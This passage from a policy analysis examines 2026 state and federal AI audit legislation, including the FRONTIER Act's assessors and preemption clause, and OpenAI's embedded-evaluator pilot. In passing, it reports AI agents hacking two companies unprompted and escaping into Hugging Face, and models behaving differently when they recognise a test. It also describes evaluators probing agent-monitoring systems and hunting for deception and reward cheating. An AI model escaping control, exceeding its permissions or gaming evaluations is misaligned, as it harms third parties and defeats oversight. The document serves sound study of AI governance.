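OpenAI's endorsement at least put it on the opposite side from these associations. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past, which could mean that it had stayed silent or had quietly opposed them. He did not name those bills, but he was formally endorsing SB 813 and AB 1405 for the first time and had already signalled support for SB 1119.

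### SB 1119 and the compulsory audit of children's chatbots

SB 1119 is the only one of the three audit bills that requires OpenAI to be audited. The July version would have required operators of companion chatbots to have their compliance with the bill independently audited every year. The Attorney General would have written professional standards for the auditors and could have shared information from their reports with prosecutors.

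The final law keeps the independent audits and adds a right to sue, which companies usually resist. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Operators must also limit how long minors can use a chatbot and alert parents if it detects a threat of self-harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that legislators named the measure after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving advice from ChatGPT.

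Supporting this law could cost OpenAI significant money, and families could use a critical audit report against the company. But the audit concerns children's safety, not catastrophic risk. OpenAI also had reason to support SB 1119 because opposing a bill named after a ChatGPT user who had died would have looked terrible. Lehane pointed out that the bill built on protections already in OpenAI's products, which suggests that the company was already paying part of the cost.

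Before 2026, California legislators tried several times to require AI audits, but they removed the audit clauses from SB 53, a health care bill and an earlier chatbot law, and Newsom vetoed another chatbot bill. SB 1119, which Newsom signed, was the first California law to require an independent audit of AI systems.

### Massachusetts and Anthropic's June proposal

In the same statement, Lehane said OpenAI supported "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts". Anthropic had endorsed the Massachusetts evaluator requirement in June, while OpenAI had still been reviewing the requirement before declaring support.

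This part of the statement attracted less attention than the California endorsements, but it is better evidence of OpenAI's view of frontier audits. Massachusetts legislators were still working on the bill and could have weakened or dropped the audit requirement, and a developer's public support made that a little harder to justify. However, OpenAI backed only the audits, which left it free to object to the rest of the bill.

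Anthropic had also set out a more specific plan in June. Amodei wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation" and compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

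The accompanying framework, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have evaluators read a developer's unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models, and publish a review of the quality of its reasoning, its redactions and any disagreement about the level of risk. Government or pooled funding could pay the evaluators, so they would not depend on the companies they review. This amounts to an adequacy assessment with publication and consequences, the provisions that a company only pretending to want audits would have most reason to avoid.

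In its September statement, OpenAI called for independent assessment but did not specify who would pay the assessor, what the assessor could publish, or whether a bad result would stop a release. It did say that governments should set common safety limits for slowing or stopping development. Anthropic's earlier proposal committed the company to more, but it was still only a proposal, and Anthropic could expect legislators to soften it.

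### Capabilities and the other explanations

Lehane wrote that OpenAI now supported bills it had not endorsed before "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". There is good evidence that the jump was real. OpenAI's models had hacked two companies without being told to, Astra had crossed a critical threshold, and the company said that agents could now do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. OpenAI had also paused work and delayed a release at its own expense, which suggests that its concern was sincere.

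The explanation also fits Altman's Senate testimony in 2023, when he wanted licensing only for much more advanced systems. If OpenAI believed by 2026 that such systems were close, it could support strict rules without having changed its principles.

But OpenAI's earlier objections about federal expertise and differing state laws apply just as much to more capable models. Lehane hoped that states would converge on common rules that Congress could later adopt, an approach he called "reverse federalism". This is a reasonable answer to the objection about differing laws, but OpenAI could have proposed it in 2025.

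The desire to repair its reputation explains OpenAI's August request well, because the rule it asked for closely matched its own accident. It explains the company's support for audits less well, because OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audit bill in May, two months before it disclosed the breach. The incident can't have started the change, although it probably sped it up and made OpenAI more vocal. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed escapes of their own, but Meta did not join OpenAI in asking California for a stricter law, so an embarrassing incident is not enough by itself to make a company request one.

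Employees plausibly influenced OpenAI's change of position in ways the petition does not capture well. The signatories asked for tools to control the pace of development, and Lehane made a similar request in the September statement, calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also cited an essay in which Pachocki urged "extreme caution". One OpenAI signatory, Jason Wolfe, had asked for more transparency about frontier training and the internal use of models, which is close to what the company requested from California three weeks later. Senior researchers may well have persuaded the policy team. If so, the new position partly reflects a change of belief, not just a concession to staff, because the people whose views had changed were helping to run the company.

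Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a monitoring duty would push costs onto smaller developers and create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI, which had already paid for the safeguards. OpenAI itself had told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not. Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

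The moat argument is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53's heaviest duties do not apply to small developers, and OpenAI asked Congress to exempt startups as well. Any advantage would be over large rivals that had spent less on monitoring. SB 813 offers a subtler advantage. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, so a developer that takes part can influence the standards assessors later use to judge it. But the groups will also include safety experts, and OpenAI's rivals can send engineers too.

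OpenAI may also have been adapting to the federal government, which by July was already intervening in releases case by case. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. A company that can lose weeks of sales to an unpredictable decision has good reason to prefer a published rule and a known assessor. Supporting legislation for that reason would be strategic, but OpenAI would have made much the same statement if it sincerely feared the technology.

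Genuine alarm among OpenAI's researchers probably explains why the company changed its position so much in a few weeks. Public and political pressure explains why it chose bills that were already certain or nearly certain to become law. Its position on Massachusetts is better evidence of commitment to audits than its endorsements of SB 813 and AB 1405. Those endorsements are very weak evidence, because neither bill requires developers to be audited and a purely strategic company would have endorsed both.

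The companies were still under pressure at the end of September, but the federal government was offering them an easier option. WilmerHale reports that top AI executives, whom it does not name, met President Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that favoured self-regulation over government oversight. If OpenAI was among them, its endorsement would be hard to reconcile with the statement three weeks earlier that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them.

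### Whether OpenAI "has supported" the 2025 laws

Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315" and the Massachusetts audits. The claim is misleading for SB 53 and the RAISE Act but accurate for SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed before either chamber voted.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 while it was before the legislature, and it subpoenaed one of the bill's sponsors. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act only when Hochul signed it.

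Some journalists have instead overstated OpenAI's opposition to SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI lobbied against the bill, and Constantin writes that OpenAI once fought it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which is true of the industry but does not establish what OpenAI did. OpenAI did not openly oppose SB 53, but its August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for a broad exemption, so it is fairer to say that OpenAI tried to soften the bill than that it supported or fought it.

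OpenAI has accepted both laws since they passed, and it may have meant only that. But in the same statement, Lehane admitted that the company had reconsidered its position on some of California's 2026 bills. His account of why OpenAI changed its mind would have been easier to believe if he had said the same about SB 53.

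## The FRONTIER Act: federal audits and the displacement of state laws

In its September statement, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, and a bill of that kind was already before the House. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one of them, Erin Houchin, citing the escape as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released an earlier draft in June, so the escape did not inspire the bill.

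The FRONTIER Act would require federal audits of the largest AI developers. It would also stop states from imposing similar duties, so a company could support it either to bring about the audits or to avoid state laws.

### Who would have to do what

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years. A developer enters a higher tier only if it exceeds both financial thresholds, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

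| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report every three months on risks from internal use of models |
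| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before it sells anything and, with almost no revenue, escape both the IVO and the compliance audit. King would let either threshold trigger the duties. He also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law might miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power to train because of better algorithms.

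### The compliance audit

The annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, with much the same rules on the auditor's competence, independence and fee, and on the report's contents and publication. The developer must give the auditor access to staff and systems as well as records, subject to similar security restrictions.

The bill makes an important improvement on Illinois's law by giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Illinois's law lists the topics a framework must address but lets the company choose its commitments. Federal regulations could require commitments specific enough to audit, which would make it harder for a company to pass an audit by promising very little. How much harder would depend on the regulations, which have not been written yet.

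The FRONTIER Act's text is inconsistent about what federal officials would see. One clause gives them the redacted audit report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress would need to fix this, because an official who sees only the redacted version cannot tell whether the developer has hidden an embarrassing finding.

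### The adequacy assessment

A very large developer would also have to retain an IVO of its choice from those the Under Secretary had licensed. To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate.

The assessment would work as follows:

1. The IVO examines the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models that the company uses only internally. It reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the report first.
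2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about any recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must send a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for instance after an incident. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge a redaction they consider too broad, and the Under Secretary then reviews the redaction.

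This would be much more demanding than anything in Illinois. The weak point is the standard for acceptable risk. The bill requires only enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

On a simple reading, this is a comparison of expected values. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. Most people would probably find a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster unacceptable. The bill sets no maximum probability and does not require anyone to consider whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who get the benefits. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but a developer could argue in court that those requirements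 went beyond the statute.

King expects competition among IVOs to improve their work, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent assessor. However, developers may not want a strict one either. The main check on leniency is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. The bill also gives IVOs, but not developers, immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of willful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would take on work that could expose them to claims worth billions, but the immunity also leaves IVOs with less to lose from a careless assessment.

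### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that breaks the audit or assessment rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A year-long breach could therefore bring fines of up to $365 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. The federal Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could both sue.

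The bill does not expressly require developers to adopt an IVO's recommendations, but the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might create such a requirement. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and then challenge a final order in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

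These strong powers depend on a vague definition. The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but does not say how likely or how close the harm must be. A cautious Secretary might never use the powers, while an aggressive one might use them against a model whose danger was still speculative.

Companies would get some protection in return. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Federal interventions had delayed or suspended several models over the preceding summer, so even a developer with no interest in audits could reasonably value this clause for commercial reasons.

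### From the June draft to the July bill

The sponsors' discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covered far more than frontier safety. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) puts it at 269 pages, with provisions on employment, education, cybersecurity and fraud. The sponsors turned its frontier safety provisions into a separate bill and changed them considerably:

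| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Only very large developers |
| Who checks compliance | The IVO, twice a year | A separate auditor, once a year |
| Who runs the system | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorised for three years | A new Under Secretary, with no comparable funding clause |
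| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | None |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those imposing new duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks |
| Expiry | After three years, for the audits and the displacement of state laws | None |

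On a yearly average, the revenue threshold for an IVO is about 3.3 times higher in the July bill, because the figure is ten times larger but covers three years instead of one. The new spending threshold probably excludes more companies.

The June clause on state laws provoked the most opposition. According to DLA Piper, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the clause. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained instead that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

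The sponsors' changes won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had described the June draft as "net-negative as written", called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, considered the July bill meaningfully better than the draft.

The July clause covers fewer subjects but takes more from the states in other ways. The June draft left states free to regulate what happens after a model is deployed, while the July bill would bar them from imposing new duties to report incidents involving deployed models. The July bill would also displace state laws permanently, whereas under the June draft states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the law. Companies that wanted to keep the states out would then have had to argue for renewal.

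### What OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law on 2 June, two days before the sponsors released their draft. Khan (2026) reproduces the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add stronger federal testing, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. It was already calling this approach "reverse federalism".

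The blueprint included an annual compliance audit of large developers. It also asked for periodic technical assessments by private, CAISI-certified organisations, covering areas such as security, internal use of models and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. CAISI would also test the most capable models before release, but it could not block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

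Eight days later, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, the plan for publicly reported third-party assessments that accompanied Amodei's call for binding regulation. The plans differ most in what happens when an assessor finds a serious problem:

| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the safeguards? | CAISI before release, and certified private assessors periodically | Qualified third parties | A licensed IVO, at least every six months |
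| Can the government stop a model? | No | Yes, if it fails to meet high safety standards | Yes, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk |

The bill is therefore stricter than OpenAI's blueprint but less strict than Anthropic's framework on the power to stop a model. It omits the pre-release CAISI test that OpenAI proposed, though an IVO's continuing access might reveal some of the same problems.

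The idea of licensed private assessors also has a history at Anthropic. King notes that in April 2023 its co-founder Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would set goals and private regulators would compete to achieve them. They made the proposal three years before the public pressure of 2026, so it is some evidence that people at Anthropic support independent assessment for its own sake.

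Khan's main finding is that OpenAI's blueprint specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the assessment system that would replace them. The evaluation methods, definitions of key terms and pool of qualified assessors did not yet exist. OpenAI used "severe risk" throughout the sections on testing, whistleblowers and liability without defining it. Khan warns that Congress could displace the state laws quickly and then take years to build a federal system that can replace them.

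This criticism is right about the danger but a little unfair to OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI devoted much more space to CAISI and the assessors than to preemption, which it covered in a single sentence. It proposed preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", so it did not ask Congress to remove the state laws first. But the sentence was imprecise, as Khan points out, because it referred to "the same frontier safety risks" without saying where those risks end. The better version of Khan's argument is that the two halves of the bargain are unequal in practice, because Congress can bar states from acting with one clause, whereas a working assessment system needs staff, methods and money.

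Khan also questions whether private assessors are necessary. Accrediting private firms makes sense when there are too many assessments for the government to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Federal employees might assess them sooner and more independently, though the government would have to compete with AI companies' salaries for the same few experts. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor the FRONTIER Act addresses this option.

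### What OpenAI endorsed on 15 September

At a roundtable with legislators in Washington on 15 September, Lehane said that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for third-party reviews of the largest developers. OpenAI had already asked for mandatory federal audits in its June blueprint, and Lehane had repeated the request in July. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* nevertheless describes the September statement as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement of this kind. It may have been the first time OpenAI had supported one in a specific bill.

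Support for "parts of" a bill is conditional, and its significance depends on which parts. Lehane's support for third-party reviews could cover the compliance audit, the IVO's adequacy assessment or both. OpenAI's June blueprint suggests the company would have little trouble accepting the compliance audit, incident reporting or the clause on state laws. Accepting the emergency orders would be a bigger concession, because in June OpenAI wanted developers to keep the final decision on releases. It may have changed its position since, as its 9 September statement called for government limits on when development should slow or stop.

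The endorsement came while the bill was still in committee, which makes it more informative than OpenAI's praise six days earlier for California bills that had already passed. The cost to OpenAI could also be substantial if the company meant the IVO assessment. But a company that wanted to get rid of state laws would also have had good reason to praise the audits, since they make the bill easier for Democrats to support.

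It is unclear where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI stand on the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors' announcement quotes the six members of Congress but no companies. Anthropic's June framework suggests the company would support the IVO assessments and might want stronger powers to stop a release, but that is an inference from a different proposal.

### Which state laws would go

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and verification, and incident reporting. "New" could mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, in which case the Illinois audit law would survive, or it could mean any obligations that go beyond the federal ones.

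The sponsors apparently intend the broader meaning. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at existing laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but King describes it as displacing new state laws. Courts might give the summary some weight, but they would start from the text, and companies and states could spend years disputing what one adjective means.

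On either reading, the clause would block the pending audit requirement in Massachusetts and Gounardes's attempt to add audits to the RAISE Act. California's SB 1119 should survive, because the FRONTIER Act preserves laws that protect minors. SB 813 and AB 1405 probably would too, since they place duties on the state and auditors rather than developers. State whistleblower laws fall outside the three areas, which partly compensates for the missing federal protection.

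The clause also protects any developer of an AI model, including one too small for the federal audit requirements. For example, a company that trains a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and spends $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would not require one, and under the broader reading it would also stop Illinois from requiring one.

The bill could also displace state laws before its own requirements take effect. Its clause on state laws has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill. If that happened on 1 January 2027, developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor. The Illinois audits also begin on 1 January 2028, so compliance audits would be delayed little, but California's existing duty to publish and follow a framework could lapse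 for up to a year. The adequacy assessments would start a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with capacity to do them, and the bill sets no deadline for issuing that licence. If the rules took the full 180 days, the assessments could hardly begin before the middle of 2028.

### One national system or a federal minimum?

Supporters of the clause want one competent system, and they can cite the case OpenAI made for federal expertise when it opposed SB 1047. King adds that different state laws could create duplicate paperwork or even make it impossible for a company to comply with all of them. Trahan argues that a single standard would protect the public without slowing innovation. A single system could also let scarce assessors spend their time examining models instead of preparing similar reports for several states.

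The contradictions are mostly hypothetical so far. The three state laws are very similar, and Illinois already accepts federal rules that include equivalent audits. A company that passed the federal compliance audit might therefore satisfy Illinois law without preemption. The argument is stronger for the future, because a state could adopt an incompatible audit standard or refuse to recognise the federal one.

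Opponents want Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. On 16 September, the day after Lehane's endorsement, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), made three main demands:

- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent audits should be mandatory.
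- States should keep the right to add requirements to a strong federal floor.

The signatories included Encode, the Secure AI Project, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, and also the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. They warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They were writing about the framework the Senate was drafting and did not mention the FRONTIER Act, but their demands are useful to compare with it.

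The FRONTIER Act would meet the demand for mandatory audits and partly meet the demand for government standards, since officials would set minimum requirements but IVOs would propose their own methods. It clearly fails the third demand. It is more debatable whether the act would replace strong laws with weak ones. Its IVO assessment and daily fines would be stronger than anything in the three state laws it targets for very large developers, but the federal law could be weaker for smaller frontier developers. States would also lose the ability to respond if federal officials licensed lenient IVOs or enforced the law half-heartedly, and Congress's past inaction gives them some reason to worry.

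The dispute was still active in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. But Congress can displace state law by statute, so EPIC's argument that no president or agency can erase state laws would not be enough to defeat the FRONTIER Act.

### Separating support for audits from support for preemption

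A company's endorsement of the whole bill cannot show which part it wants. Its reaction to other combinations would be more useful. The table shows how three hypothetical companies would respond to three federal bills:

| What the company wants | Audits, with states free to add more | Audits and preemption | Preemption without audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, whatever happens to state laws | Supports | Supports | Opposes |
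| Audits within a single national system | Accepts | Supports | Opposes |
| Relief from state laws | Opposes | Supports | Supports |

All three would support the FRONTIER Act's combination of federal audits and displacement of state laws. Telling them apart would require offering the audits alone, or seeing whether the company fights a bill that removes state laws without replacing them. The second test is realistic because the White House asked in March for a light national law that would preempt state ones. Trade associations have also campaigned for preemption, and their members can choose whether to object.

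A company that refused to back federal audits without the displacement of state laws could still be sincere, because it might fear that 50 states would each demand a different audit. Legislators could address this by requiring states to accept any federal audit at least as demanding as their own. A company concerned mainly about duplication would have little reason to reject that change. Legislators could also keep state audit laws in force until the federal audits started, which a company that cared about safety would have little reason to oppose. If a company lobbied against both changes, its motive would more likely be relief from state laws.

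OpenAI's record fits the middle row of the table best. It endorsed the Illinois and Massachusetts audits, which came without federal preemption, and told states to raise their requirements until Congress acted. That is decent evidence that it would accept audits without preemption, at least temporarily. A more cynical interpretation is that OpenAI supports state laws because each one strengthens the case for a federal law that replaces them all. But OpenAI would have to comply with the state laws in the meantime, and Congress might never act, so this would be a risky strategy for a company that only wanted less regulation.

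Anthropic had also supported audits in Illinois and Massachusetts without any promise of preemption. Google, Microsoft and xAI took no visible part in the Illinois debate. If they supported the FRONTIER Act, the removal of state laws would more plausibly explain their support than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### The bill in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026, and there was no sign that either of the House committees considering it had voted on it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of 9 September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and companies will have to decide again which parts to support.

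## The promise to place outside evaluators inside the companies

A developer that wants outside checks can admit assessors without waiting for a law. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act may never pass. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models, records and staff.

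Keeping this promise burdens a developer more than writing a letter in support of a bill, so it is better evidence of commitment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the main burdens. Evaluators on the premises are likely to see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. They may uncover improprieties that hurt the company's reputation or lead to lawsuits, and they take up staff time.

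Outsiders also need this kind of access to find some of the most serious risks. Until recently they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers appear while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

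### The September pledges

Charnock and colleagues describe two short trials that came first. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly view the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

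In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this, and that such evaluators are key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. He was therefore offering something close to a compliance audit years before any law would require one. Altman replied the same day that "employee-like access" for independent evaluators was a great idea and that OpenAI would provide it too.

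Within a week the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also expressed support. Because five leaders said much the same thing so close together, each statement is weak evidence about the person who made it. Amodei's deserves more weight because he went first and did not make his promise conditional on his rivals' actions. Altman was matching a competitor while the public was alarmed about OpenAI's own agents, so a purely strategic company would probably have made the same pledge.

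### What outside researchers asked for

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published conditions that they thought would make embedded evaluation credible. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has five main points:

- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
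- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with narrow redactions, and speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies should not be able to punish an unflattering report with a lawsuit or a loss of funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the highly privileged employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

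Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists, signed the letter. So did people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which were already doing this work or hoping to do it. METR also belongs to the forum, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). These organisations would benefit from generous access, but the conditions resemble those Brundage and colleagues had proposed for audits in January.

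Charnock and colleagues went further and called for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer would publish a plan for acting on the recommendations, and serious unresolved problems would go to its board and eventually to the government.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, just over nine weeks after Altman's pledge, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of what each will do:

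- Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again.
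- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat for rewards.

The fullest account of the terms comes from one of the assessors, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds further details. The table compares these terms with Altman's pledge and the conditions in the open letter:

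| Subject | Pledge or open letter | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of privileged employees | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's further requests |
| Scope | Risks, serious incidents and company practices | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
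| Payment | Not dependent on findings, and secure after bad ones | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Publication | Evaluator controls the text; redactions only for critical interests | Transluce and Apollo Research write their own reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Disputes | Direct contact with the board | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |
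| Conflicts of interest | No ownership or other significant business | Disclosures and cooling-off periods |

The pilot goes well beyond testing a finished model from outside. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

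Transluce and Apollo Research can also explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work. Transluce intends to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This lets readers judge how much to trust the result and makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing, though it doesn't give Transluce the missing information.

The arrangement for disputes is also fairly good. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted findings. However, the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and Transluce has not described any outside body that could overrule the committee.

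The biggest restriction on Transluce is that it is not allowed to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model OpenAI had not released, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

### Talking to employees

The pilot also restricts what assessors can learn from OpenAI's staff. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo Research cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

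Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that half of a monitoring system's alerts go unread. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are unavailable, Apollo Research cannot publish the claim. It can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be wrong or hold grudges, but it also gives the company considerable influence over evidence from its own staff.

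Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers such conversations important because employees tell outsiders what they are missing.

The assessors have good technical access, so they may learn a lot about OpenAI's models, but they will see much less of its daily practice. None of the four assignments, as OpenAI and the assessors describe them, is a compliance audit of OpenAI's safety framework, so the pilot does not try out the kind of audit that OpenAI endorsed in Illinois.

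### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

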